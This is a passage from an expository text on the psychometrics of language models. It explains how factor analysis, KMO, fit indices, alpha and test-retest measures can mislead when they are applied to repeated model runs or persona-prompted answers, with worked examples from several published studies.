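The Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin index (KMO) is more demanding. It compares the correlations with the partial correlations, which are what remains between two items after accounting for all the others:

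KMO = sum of squared correlations / (sum of squared correlations + sum of squared partial correlations)

If many items share a factor, the partial correlations are small and KMO is close to 1. If items correlate only in isolated pairs, the other items explain none of that correlation and KMO is 0.5, however strong the correlation is. Peereboom and colleagues require a KMO of at least 0.6, while Vogelsmeier and colleagues require at least 0.8.

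On a questionnaire about dark personality traits, answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed Bartlett's test but failed KMO, and Peereboom and colleagues concluded that there was no underlying factor. For GPT-3.5, however, KMO may have failed because the items were too closely related. Its averages on all four traits were between 1.68 and 1.70 on a six-point scale, with standard deviations of 1.66 or 1.67, which is roughly what would result if one run in seven answered 6 to everything and the rest answered 1. The items would then be almost interchangeable. KMO uses partial correlations, which require inverting the correlation matrix, and this is numerically unstable when items are so similar. The same answers also failed the check for excessive overlap between items.

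Another common error message is that a covariance matrix is not positive definite, meaning that some weighted sum of the variables has a variance of zero or less. The observed matrix has this problem if an item is constant, if one item duplicates another, or if there are no more rows than items. The estimated covariance matrix of the factors can have it too. For GPT-4 with demographic personas, Petrov and colleagues reported a negative eigenvalue, which implies a negative variance. They attributed it to very high covariances between the factors. This is plausible, because a covariance matrix computed directly from complete rows can't have a negative eigenvalue.

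Estimated correlations between factors can exceed 1, which is impossible for real correlations. In the four-item example, suppose that items on the same factor correlate at 0.50 and items on different factors at 0.55. The model can reproduce these correlations only with a factor correlation of 0.55/0.50, or 1.1. This means that the items group by something other than the intended traits. Peereboom and colleagues found factor correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5. They then ran an exploratory analysis, in which the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, so the wording of the items is a likely cause.

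Error variances can also turn out negative. If one item correlates at 0.9 with each of two others, but those two correlate at only 0.7, the first item's squared loading has to be 1.16. Its total variance is 1, so its error variance would be −0.16. Statisticians call all such results improper solutions.

Finally, the software may fail to converge on a best set of values, for example when the items are only weakly correlated. If the loadings are close to zero, the factor correlation is multiplied by numbers close to zero, so any value for it fits about equally well. Repeated runs of a fixed prompt with separate presentation create this situation, because the true covariances between items are all zero. A one-factor model may still converge on such data, and its RMSEA may look excellent, since loadings of zero correctly predict covariances of zero. CFI will be erratic, because the baseline model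 fits just as well.

A failed estimation supports a weaker conclusion than a converged solution with poor fit. With poor fit, even the best version of the proposed structure differs from the data by a known amount, and the researcher can check which covariances it reproduces badly. A failed estimation provides no solution to examine in this way. The structure may be wrong, but the failure may also be due to too few independent rows, too many nearly constant items or poor starting values.

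A researcher can narrow down the cause of a failed estimation by simulating answers that follow the proposed structure, with the same number of rows and equally little variation, and counting how often the estimation fails. If it rarely fails, the failure on the real answers is evidence against the structure. A human comparison group helps less if its answers vary more than the model's. In the study by Peereboom and colleagues, the estimation worked for people and failed for both GPT models, but on emotionality, for example, the standard deviation was 0.66 for people and 0.15 for GPT-3.5.

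### The number of rows

With a language model, the researcher can produce almost any number of rows, and the number enters directly into chi-square, RMSEA and CFI.

Suppose a researcher has one row of answers for each of 50 personas and fits a one-factor model to ten items, with a minimum discrepancy F of 0.8. The researcher then asks each persona the same questions 19 more times at a temperature of 0, which yields exact copies of the original rows. For CFI, assume that the baseline model has a discrepancy of 4.

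| | 50 rows | The same rows, 20 times each |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 50 | 1,000 |
| Chi-square (35 degrees of freedom) | 39 | 799 |
| RMSEA | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| CFI | 0.97 | 0.81 |

A chi-square of 39 is well below the rejection threshold of 49.8, and a chi-square of 799 is far above it. Yet every entry in the covariance matrix is only 2% smaller, because the divisor is now 999 instead of 49, and the correlations, SRMR and alpha are exactly the same.

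Even if a single factor were exactly right, 50 independent rows would produce a discrepancy of about 35/49, or 0.71, by chance, so the observed 0.8 is unremarkable. With 1,000 independent rows, chance would produce only about 0.035. The formulas assume that all 1,000 rows are independent, so they count nearly all of the 0.8 as real misfit, even though 950 of the rows are copies that only repeat the chance patterns in the first 50.

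Adding new personas rather than duplicates averages out chance errors, and RMSEA settles at a value that reflects how wrong the factor structure is for that population of personas. Duplicates can also appear by accident. When Vogelsmeier and colleagues asked language models to invent students, some of the students had the same name and demographic details.

### Clustered rows

Real data sets often have rows in clusters, such as several runs per persona or per language model, though they seldom consist of exact copies. Einwiller and colleagues analysed 170 rows, ten runs from each of 17 language models. The formula gives their RMSEA of 0.137 for the 40-item scale when the 170 rows are treated as independent respondents. Because the rows come from only 17 language models, part of that misfit could be due to chance.

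The simplest and strictest correction is to average the runs, leaving one row per persona or language model, but this often leaves too few rows for a CFA. With 17 averaged rows and 40 items, for example, the covariance matrix is not positive definite. Using all 170 rows avoids the error message only because random variation between runs makes the matrix positive definite. The resulting factors mix differences between language models with random variation within them.

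In the study of 25 language models, each of the 15 runs per model had a weight of 1/15, for an effective sample of 25. Equal weights correct the number of respondents but leave the correlations unchanged. This stops the repeated runs from inflating chi-square, but 25 respondents are still very few for 240 items.

Researchers with more clusters have two better options. Cluster-robust methods fit the usual factor model, then adjust chi-square and the standard errors for the similarity of rows within a cluster. Two-level CFA splits the covariances into between-cluster and within-cluster parts and fits a separate factor model to each. When the clusters are personas and the items share a conversation, two-level CFA separates persona differences from carry-over. Both methods need many clusters, preferably well over the number of items, and 50 personas with 20 runs each count as only 50 clusters.

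### Answers on a five-point scale

Maximum likelihood estimation assumes continuous, normally distributed answers. Ratings from 1 to 5 only approximate this, and the approximation gets worse when a language model answers mostly 4 and never 1. The chi-square statistic then does not follow its expected distribution, even if the factor structure is right.

One correction keeps maximum likelihood and rescales chi-square according to how far the answers depart from a normal distribution. Another treats each rating as a rough measurement of a continuous, normally distributed opinion. The respondent answers 4, for example, when that opinion lies between two thresholds. The software uses the frequencies of the ratings to estimate the thresholds and then the correlations between the underlying opinions (polychoric correlations). It usually fits the factor model to these correlations by weighted least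 squares.

Polychoric correlations need answers in every category. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared people with language models on two scales, one about PCs and one about mobile devices. Even with extra persona information, the language models chose the lowest category in only about 1.3% of answers, less than a tenth of the human rate. At that rate, 50 rows contain on average less than one such answer per item, too few to estimate a threshold. Merging the two lowest categories makes the estimation possible but discards the difference between them. Alpha does not reveal the problem. It stayed near 0.94, within 0.02 of the human value, because the item variances and the total variance had shrunk in similar proportions.

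The usual cutoffs do not apply to weighted least squares either. Xia and Yang showed in 2019 that weighted least squares tends to give a lower RMSEA and a higher CFI than maximum likelihood for the same wrong structure. A researcher who switches to this method because it is designed for ratings, but keeps the old cutoffs, will therefore accept wrong structures more often.

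## Repeated runs of one model

Researchers who give one language model the same questionnaire hundreds of times often find no sensible factor structure in its answers. If the runs resemble a population, with each run standing for a different person, the missing structure is evidence that the questionnaire does not work for the model. But it may mean very little if the runs resemble one person filling in the same form repeatedly, because one person's repeated answers need not have the structure of a population's.

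### One person answering many times

The argument for the one-person view begins with the fact that a factor model describes differences between people. When psychologists report five factors in a personality questionnaire, they mean that people differ along five dimensions. Molenaar notes in *On the relation between person-oriented and subject-specific approaches* that factor analysis, like regression and analysis of variance, examines variation across a sample of people and generalises to the population they came from.

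In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) give the example of Einstein, whose intelligence can explain why he scores higher on an intelligence test than somebody else. But the standard factor model treats each person's intelligence as a constant, which can't covary with anything, so the model doesn't explain how Einstein arrived at any of his own answers.

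A structure found between people need not exist within any of them. Psychologists can check this with Cattell's P-technique, which dates from the 1940s. They give one person the same measures on many occasions, then factor-analyse the occasions as if they were people. Correlations between people and within a person can even have opposite signs. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, give the example of typing. People who type faster tend to make fewer errors, because they are better typists, but anyone who tries to type faster than usual makes more.

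In 2004 Peter Molenaar used the concept of ergodicity to generalize this point. Borsboom and Haslbeck explain that statistical results carry over from populations to individuals only if nobody's answers have a trend over time and the same process generates everyone's answers. *Ergodicity in psychology* reports that Molenaar considered these conditions extremely unlikely to hold in psychology and concluded that "What is lacking is the scientific study of the individual". A language model with a fixed version and a fixed prompt has no trend from run to run, so it meets the first condition better than any person does. The second condition fails whenever two models have different average answers.

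There is some evidence that the factor structure across people differs from the structure within individuals. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which Molenaar and others gave each simulated person a different factor structure, with one factor for some and two or more for others. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the population very well. Borsboom and colleagues also cite a 1998 study by Borkenau and Ostendorf, who found that the Big Five structure across people differed substantially from the structure within individuals.

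Borsboom and colleagues argue that if a trait is highly stable, one person's repeated answers will have no factor structure, because the trait does not vary and nearly all the variation in the answers is error. They call such a trait "locally irrelevant", meaning that it explains differences between people but not variation within one person. A language model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt closely matches this case.

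Suppose that language models differ in extraversion, with a standard deviation of 0.5 rating points, and that a model's extraversion shifts its answers to all ten items of a scale equally. The researcher presents the items separately, and chance varies each answer independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. One run from each of many models then gives an alpha of about 0.91, while hundreds of runs from any single model give an expected alpha of 0. An alpha near 0 across runs of one model is therefore not evidence for or against the model having the trait, because a model with no traits would produce the same result.

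Weinberger argued in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within the individual. In a reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom grants that the argument brings out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models. If Weinberger is right, anyone who claims that extraversion causes a language model's answers should be able to change the model's extraversion, for example by further training, and see the answers change together. Repeated runs of an unchanged model can't provide that evidence, whatever their factor structure.

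### Many people in one model

The population view has some basis because a language model learns from text by a huge number of people. If it gives "agree" a probability of 70%, that could describe one indecisive respondent or a population in which 70% agree. Borsboom and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity in human testing. A 70% chance of a correct answer may belong to John himself, or it may mean that 70% of the people at John's level always get the item right and the other 30% never do. Researchers can sometimes tell which case holds by looking at answers to several items, but a single item isn't enough.

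When a model answers items in one conversation, it draws each answer in the light of the earlier ones. The probability of a whole set of answers a₁ to aₖ is then:

P(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × … × P(aₖ | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Any joint distribution can be written as such a product, including the distribution of answers in a human population. At a temperature of 1, a model that had learned the human probabilities correctly would therefore produce answers indistinguishable from those of a random sample of people. Their alpha and factor structure would match the human values, apart from sampling error.

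When the items are presented separately, the formula simplifies to P(a₁) × P(a₂) × … × P(aₖ). The answers to each item could then match the human distribution exactly, but all the covariances between items would be zero. A fair test of the population view therefore requires presenting the items together.

Temperatures below 1 distort the sample but would not hide the structure. Suppose 60% of people agree with one item, and 90% of those who agree also agree with a second item, compared with 10% of the rest. The two items correlate at 0.79. At a temperature of 0.5, 69% of runs would agree with the first item, and 99% of those would agree with the second, compared with 1% of the rest. The correlation would rise to 0.97. Lower temperatures make the simulated population less varied but more coherent, until every run gives the same answers.

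Scores from repeated runs mostly vary much less than scores from people, as the standard deviations for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 showed. The population view also predicts that the two will vary about equally. The smaller variation is not surprising for chatbots, because their developers train them further to respond as a single assistant.

### A test with 401 runs per model

Peereboom and colleagues tested the population view directly in 2024 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, three OpenAI models that are long superseded. They reasoned that if the models contained the same traits as people, the factor structure should appear in the models' answers at least as clearly as in people's.

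Of the 401 people recruited from a representative British sample, 365 remained after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished in under six minutes. Each model was run 401 times at randomly drawn temperatures, and at least 387 runs per model remained after invalid responses were deleted.

The respondents answered two questionnaires. The HEXACO-60 has ten items for each of six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The Dark Side of Humanity Scale has 42 items on psychopathy, entitlement, cruelty and rage. It appeared in December 2021, after the training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 ended, so neither model could have memorised it. The prompt resembled computer code and listed the items together, with a request for one coded answer to each. With this joint presentation, a model that had learned how people's answers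 correlate could have used that knowledge.

The six-trait structure fitted the human answers to the HEXACO-60 only moderately, with a CFI of 0.75, an RMSEA of 0.07 and an SRMR of 0.08. There was no fit to report for the models. The analysis gave an improper solution for GPT-3.5 Turbo, did not converge for GPT-4, and could not be run for GPT-4 Turbo because some of its answers never varied. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, chose "not at all like me" for every sadistic cruelty item in all 401 runs.

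An exploratory analysis suggested seven factors each for people and GPT-4, and five for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The human factors largely matched the intended traits. For both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, which suggests response bias. GPT-4 also had two small factors that made sense, one with a few honesty-humility items and the other with a few emotionality items.

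Varying the temperature was a weakness because it made some rows more random than others. Peereboom and colleagues therefore collected 401 more runs from each model at each of ten fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. They repeated the exploratory analysis and again found no sensible structure. The result at 1.0 is the most informative, because a model that had learned the human distribution should reproduce it exactly at that temperature.

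They also worked out what they would have concluded from average scores alone, as most earlier studies did. All three models scored higher than people on extraversion, agreeableness and openness. GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored higher on sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage, which could have led to a warning that the model was unsafe. A common next step is to check whether scores on different traits correlate as theory predicts. Honest and humble people should score low on dark traits, and the correlations with honesty-humility were:

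| Dark trait | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful psychopathy | −0.57 | 0.41 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| Grandiose entitlement | −0.50 | 0.41 | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Sadistic cruelty | −0.33 | 0.40 | −0.22 | undefined |
| Entitlement rage | −0.37 | 0.41 | −0.23 | −0.11 |

The GPT-4 scores added up items that did not belong together in its answers. A researcher relying only on the evidence above might still have declared the questionnaires valid for GPT-4 and invalid for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The four correlations for GPT-3.5 Turbo are nearly equal, probably because its scores on the four dark traits were nearly interchangeable.

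Peereboom and colleagues concluded that the questionnaires do not measure the same traits in these models as in people, and that the models may not have such traits. The results support the first claim better than the second. They are strong evidence that the three models, prompted in this way, did not behave like a random sample of British adults. But if each model is more like one person than a sample of people, its runs could lack the factor structure even if the model had all six traits.

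Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but add that honesty-humility should still correlate negatively with the dark traits even within an individual. The typing example shows that this need not be true, because a correlation across one respondent's repeated answers can differ in size or sign from the correlation across people. If both traits are constant, theory predicts no correlation. Peereboom and colleagues suggest that future studies compare variation between and within respondents, which would be a better way to resolve the question.

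### Students invented in batches of ten

In a 2025 study, Vogelsmeier and colleagues aimed to collect 1,000 rows from each of five models and got between 606 and 984 per model. Each row held the answers of one invented student, so the rows were not repeated runs. Each prompt asked a model to invent ten students, with names, ages, countries and fields of study, and to write out each student's ratings on the Motivated Strategies for Learning Questionnaire (MSLQ). Its 44 items cover five areas: intrinsic value, self-efficacy, test anxiety, cognitive strategy use and self-regulation. The prompt also asked for the students to be diverse and for each student's answers to be consistent.

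The prompt thus included an explicit instruction to act as a population, so researchers did not have to assume that the models did. It also makes the rows harder to interpret, because the model wrote all ten students in a single output. One student's ratings could influence the next student's, and a request for diversity may encourage deliberate contrasts. Each model's students came from about 100 requests, so the rows were clustered by request.

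None of the five models reproduced the expected structure well:

| Model | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR | Factors suggested by parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 7 |
| Mistral Large | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 5 |

Some human studies support a four-factor version that merges strategy use with self-regulation. This version fitted no better, and its CFI was the same to two decimal places.

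The exploratory analyses were more encouraging for Gemini and Claude. Their items formed fairly distinct groups, and most reverse-keyed items had loadings opposite in sign to the others, as they should before reverse-scoring. For both models, the items for intrinsic value, strategy use and self-regulation loaded on one broad factor. For GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral, the reverse-keyed items did not load on the factors they belonged to.

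Llama's results also show how averaging can obscure a response habit. Its ratings of individual self-regulation items had standard deviations of about 1.7 to 1.9, similar to those on the other scales, but its self-regulation score had a standard deviation of only 0.84, compared with 1.29 to 1.54 for the other four scores. Three of the nine self-regulation items are reverse-keyed. If each invented student rated everything high or everything low, reversing the scores on those three items would cancel part of the difference between students, which would explain the narrow spread.

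Vogelsmeier and colleagues called Gemini the most promising model because its simulated students varied and the relations between its scales were plausible. But on average, the other four scales predicted 92% of the variance in each Gemini scale. The researchers considered such figures far higher than in real data for all five models, although they had no human sample of their own for comparison.

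The way they collected the data may also favour structure. They first used the models' ordinary chat interfaces, which returned complete data sets within minutes. They doubted that the models had written the ratings themselves, and became more doubtful when they found that the scales were unrelated. They then switched to querying the models from a program, in small batches. Their suspicion was reasonable, since a chatbot can run code that generates random numbers. But discarding data partly because the scales lacked the expected relations makes those relations more likely to appear in the remaining data.

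### Test-retest stability

Studies of repeated runs can show whether a model gives the same answers twice. Test-retest stability is the agreement between answers to the same questionnaire on different occasions. To measure it in people, researchers test a group twice and correlate the two sets of scores. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports correlations between 0.716 and 0.931 for people on two personality questionnaires. For four language models, it used the variance of scores over 100 runs. The two measures are not comparable, because a correlation depends on how much respondents differ from each other and the variance of one model's runs does not.

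Alpha measures neither of these things. A model that gives identical answers in every run is perfectly stable, yet the alpha of its runs is undefined. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) reports a case close to this. Six models playing patients answered a questionnaire about eating disorders, with 50 independent runs per condition. In 30% of the combinations of item and condition, the score was the same in all 50 runs. The standard deviation of total scores averaged 2% to 4% of the mean for five of the models and 7.7% for the sixth.

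The most thorough recent study of repeated runs is *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. In April 2026, nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 157 items from seven questionnaires five times in Chinese and five times in English. Each item was presented separately. The study reports that most models were highly stable, as measured by test-retest correlations and the intraclass correlation (ICC). GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were among the most stable, and Kimi-K2 was less stable.

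An ICC for a single model has to use items where human research uses people. In simplified form:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between runs of the same item)

Suppose a model's average answers to different items have a variance of 1.9, while its repeated answers to the same item have a variance of 0.1. The ICC is 0.95, but the expected alpha is 0 because the items were presented separately. The ICC is high because the model reliably answers "Am the life of the party" differently from "Get stressed out easily". This shows that the model reacts consistently to each item's wording, whether or not a trait causes the reaction.

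The ICC can also fail for a stable model. Meyer and colleagues found that some of their 56 models had no variance across the 300 items of a personality questionnaire. A model that gives every item the same answer in every run is perfectly stable, but its ICC is undefined because the calculation divides zero by zero.

The retry rule may have raised the stability figures in the study of nine models. If a model refused an item or gave an unusable reply, the software repeated the question, up to five attempts in total, and kept the first valid answer. A model that refused four times and answered "4" on the fifth attempt looks the same as one that answered "4" immediately. Even with retries, 13% of items remained unanswered, and the pattern of these gaps was fairly stable. A classifier identified which of the nine models had produced a run in 67% to 78% of cases using only the gaps, and in 81%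 to 83% using the answers, compared with 11% for guessing.

Such results favour the one-person view, because runs of the same model resemble each other more than runs of different models. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using ratings of words instead of personality items. Kriegmair separated what models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, its reactions to individual words, and random noise. The word-specific reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, more than chance would produce. A model can have a recognisable pattern of answers, but a pattern specific to individual words is almost the opposite of a trait, which should affect many items in the same direction.

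Stable answers can also contradict each other. Personality questionnaires sometimes include the same item twice, and *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) used these duplicates to compare models with people. People gave the same answer both times in about 73% of cases, while the models ranged from 54% for Qwen to 99% for Gemma. The model Scout repeated its answer about 93% of the time but contradicted itself on about 21% of items with opposite meanings. The benchmark could not compare the factor structure of some models with that of people, partly because those models' answers were constant.

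Some studies express stability as a share of variance, which depends on what else varies. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models described themselves on a 36-point index of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) while playing people with low, moderate or high symptoms. Differences between runs under identical conditions made up only 6.8% of the variance. But the three personas had average scores of 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0, so even sizable fluctuations between runs would have made up a small share. The published standard deviations, between 1.5 and 4 points, imply an average variance of about 8.3 within each persona. If the three averages had been 17, 18.5 and 20, the same fluctuations would have made up about 85% of the variance. The standard deviations are therefore more informative about stability than the percentage.

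### Stability over time and temperature

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes test-retest consistency at a temperature of 0 as nearly perfect. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that researchers should still measure it. Even without random sampling, small rounding differences in the computation can change which of two almost equally probable answers a model gives, and a company may update the model without announcing it.

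Average scores can change surprisingly little with temperature once it is above 0. *Beyond BFI* (2025) tested its own questionnaire on Qwen2-72B-Instruct at temperatures up to 0.99, and the optimism score stayed between 0.57 and 0.60. However, averages are a poor guide to covariances, and at low temperatures the answers may vary too little to estimate them.

The evidence on stability over months is mixed and mostly old. *From Prompts to Constructs* cites work by Huang and others in which GPT-3.5 Turbo took a Big Five questionnaire every two weeks for about four months, and its scores remained stable across two versions of the model. Vogelsmeier and colleagues cite a study by Bisbee and others in which simulated survey answers changed considerably over three months, even though the prompt stayed the same. The study of nine models collected data in April and June 2026 but changed the instructions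 in between, so its comparison can't separate the effect of time from that of wording.

Answers can also drift within a conversation. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) distinguishes this from stability between conversations, because a model may start every conversation the same way and then change. The scores of the simulated eating-disorder patients, for example, hardly differed between new conversations, but for four of the five models tested they rose during nine exchanges about neutral topics. Vogelsmeier and colleagues noticed that even in a 44-item questionnaire, ratings often began to stray from the intended direction towards the end.

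Drift matters for factor analysis when the model answers several items in one conversation. If every run drifts by the same amount, the averages of the later items change but the covariances do not. If some runs drift more than others, scores on the later items rise and fall together across runs, and a factor analysis may find a factor that reflects only their position. Researchers can check for this by changing the order of the items from run to run and seeing whether the factor loads on the same items or on whichever items come last.

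## Prompt wording and assigned roles

Repeated runs of one prompt produce answers that vary very little, and both alpha and factor analysis rely on variation. Many researchers therefore change the prompt for each row of data by giving the model a different role, rewording the instructions, or both. They can then calculate alpha and run the factor analysis, but the differences between rows come from text the researchers wrote. The size of those differences depends on how strongly the roles contrast and how many parts of the prompt change.

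Some researchers say they assign personas to make answers vary more. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) had models fill in questionnaires and explain each rating, with personas chosen "to maximise response variability". This suited a study that needed varied language, but in a reliability study the same choice would build a higher alpha into the design.

### Fifty biographies and 25 wordings

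Serapio-García and colleagues posted their study in July 2023, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. Each prompt told the model to match one of 50 short biographies, then gave one of five introductory phrases, such as "Thinking about the statement", followed by the questionnaire item and one of five answer formats. One format used an accuracy scale from 1 to 5, and another used an agreement scale from A to E. Combining the 50 biographies, 5 phrases and 5 formats gave 1,250 rows of data per model.

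The biographies came from a collection of invented dialogue characters, and most contain little about personality. One character owns an iPhone 7 and is allergic to seafood, while another tends bar at weekends and collects single malt scotch. Each model rated 419 items separately for every combination. The items came from the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and 11 scales for related characteristics such as aggression and creativity.

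The 18 models, all now superseded, included base models, which developers train only to continue text, and instruction-tuned models, which they train further to follow requests. For five pairs of same-size models, the table gives the range of alpha across the five IPIP-NEO traits and the average convergent correlation, which is the correlation between the IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for the same trait.

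| Model | Alpha, base | Convergent correlation, base | Alpha, tuned | Convergent correlation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.03 to 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.00 to 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 |

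The largest tuned models did best. Alpha was 0.95 to 0.98 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.95 to 0.97 for GPT-4o, and both had an average convergent correlation of 0.90. Serapio-García and colleagues concluded that personality measurements are reliable and valid for some models "under specific prompting configurations", and that reliability and validity are stronger in larger and instruction-tuned models.

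The same pattern can be described more simply as an effect of instruction following. A base model has not been trained to follow an instruction to match a description, so the biographies may hardly affect its answers. A tuned model does follow the instruction, so its answers vary with the persona, which produces a high alpha. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest something similar, attributing the results to the same mechanisms that help models follow instructions and understand language. On this reading, alpha mostly measures how consistently a model plays the roles it is given.

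The base model PaLM 62B had alphas as low as −0.55, yet its omega was 1.00 for every trait. A model with no traits could produce both results if it gave every item in a row of data the same rating, and that rating changed only with the answer format. After the researcher flips the scores of the reverse-keyed items, they move in exactly the opposite direction to the others. One factor then explains all the variation, so omega is 1.00, but alpha depends on how many items have each key. Alpha would be 0.71 with 37 forward-keyed and 23 reverse-keyed items, and −0.68 with 33 and 27, which is close to PaLM's range.

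High convergent correlations also need to be compared with the correlations between different traits. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.84, but its scores for different traits still correlated at 0.55 on average, ignoring signs. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.90 and 0.42. In people, the Big Five are only weakly correlated. Something more general than the five traits must therefore have affected many of the models' answers together, perhaps how favourably each prompt led the model to describe itself.

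Both questionnaires used the same prompts, which makes this hard to investigate. If one answer format made a model describe itself more favourably, it would do so on both questionnaires and raise the convergent correlation.

Because of the risk of such shared influences, Serapio-García and colleagues looked for evidence outside questionnaires. They added trait adjectives to the 50 biographies to make 2,250 new prompts, with nine levels for each trait, such as from "extremely introverted" to "extremely extraverted". Between the lowest and highest levels, Flan-PaLM 540B's median score on the targeted trait moved by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4, and Mistral 7B Instruct's by 0.78. Four models then wrote social media posts under the same prompts, and software that infers personality from text rated the posts. The ratings correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average,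 compared with 0.38 in people.

This is good evidence that a model applies a described role consistently across two tasks. It is weaker evidence of a trait in the model, because each prompt names the trait and its level. The adjectives influence both the ratings and the posts, so we would expect the two to correlate in any model that follows the description.

### What 1,250 rows have in common

If a model's answers depended only on the biography, a table of 1,250 rows built evenly from 50 biographies would contain 50 different rows, each appearing 25 times. A correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 0.82 with 1,250 independent respondents, and from 0.67 to 0.88 with 50. The number of independent rows matters even more for weak correlations. With 1,250, a correlation of 0.06 is statistically significant at the 5% level, but with 50 it must reach 0.28.

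The number of independent rows could be even smaller, because each answer format appears in 250 rows. If the answers depend mainly on the format, the table holds little more than five independent observations. The usual corrections for clustered rows assume one kind of cluster, but each of these rows belongs to three kinds.

The shared components also limit a factor analysis. If each biography, phrase and format adds a fixed amount to the answer for each item, the answers to 300 items can vary in at most 57 independent directions: 49 from the biographies, 4 from the phrases and 4 from the formats. Any further variation must come from combinations, such as a biography having a different effect in one format, or from rounding to whole numbers.

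In an appendix, Serapio-García and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on conventional factor analysis. They were using existing tests, whose structure was already fixed, rather than building a new one. They had also duplicated the personas and combined them with wording changes, which did not produce "sufficiently random individual variance". Most importantly, in their view, they scored each trait by averaging its items, so they did not need to check the factor structure as long as the scores were reliable and passed the other validity tests.

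Only the point about duplicated personas is convincing, and it also applies to the reported alpha and omega, which come from the same covariances as a factor analysis. If the rows are too artificial for factor analysis, a high alpha or omega can't be interpreted as it would be in a human sample. Using an existing test is normally a reason to run a confirmatory analysis, to check whether the structure found in people holds for a different kind of respondent. Averaging the items also assumes that they belong together, which a factor analysis would test.

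The researchers did run an exploratory factor analysis, "with great caution". Data from 13 of the 18 models passed Bartlett's test and had a KMO above 0.50. They extracted five factors for each model, chose the rotation that gave the most interpretable result, and named each factor after the trait whose items loaded on it most strongly. For Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72% of items loaded on the expected factor. For Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, fewer than 45% did.

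Each of those steps favours agreement with the Big Five, because the researchers fixed the number of factors in advance and chose the rotation and names after seeing the data. Even so, the match was uneven. Correlations between the factor scores and the ordinary trait scores averaged 0.73 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.71 for GPT-4o, but were only 0.38 for Flan-PaLM's neuroticism, 0.41 for GPT-4o's extraversion and 0.19 for Llama 2-Chat 70B's extraversion. The alphas for these three scales were 0.97, 0.97 and 0.89.

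### Generic and demographic personas

In 2024 Petrov and colleagues, including Serapio-García, compared two kinds of persona. The 150 generic personas came from the same collection of invented characters. The 1,000 demographic personas came from real participants in a BBC personality survey of 2009 to 2011, and listed details such as age, sex, ethnic background, education, occupation, income and number of children. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same 104 items for both kinds, with the same wording and a temperature of 0.

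With generic personas, alpha reached 0.70 on all 13 subscales for GPT-4 and on 11 for GPT-3.5, for which it was lower on extraversion (0.58) and verbal aggression (0.63). With demographic personas, alpha reached 0.70 on only 4 subscales for GPT-4 and 3 for GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5's alpha was between 0.10 and 0.50 on six subscales.

A researcher testing GPT-4 on the same items would have called the questionnaires reliable if they had used only generic personas, but would have called most of them unreliable if they had used only demographic personas. Petrov and colleagues suggest that this is because the generic descriptions mention habits and interests, which are closer to personality, whereas demographic details are only weakly related to it even in people.

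Given that weak relation, a model could get a low alpha because it correctly treats demographics as poor predictors of personality. Suppose it has learned that age and income shift people's answers by about a tenth of a point. At a temperature of 0, nearly every persona then gets the same answer to a given item, and the rating changes only where two ratings were already almost equally likely. The items that change differ from persona to persona, so alpha is low. The demographic personas' answers did cluster around 2 and 4, on the socially desirable side of each trait.

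A high alpha also does not show that generic personas produced five separate traits, because the correlations between the Big Five scores were much higher than in the human data. If a cheerful description raises extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness together and lowers neuroticism, alpha rises on every scale while the traits become harder to tell apart.

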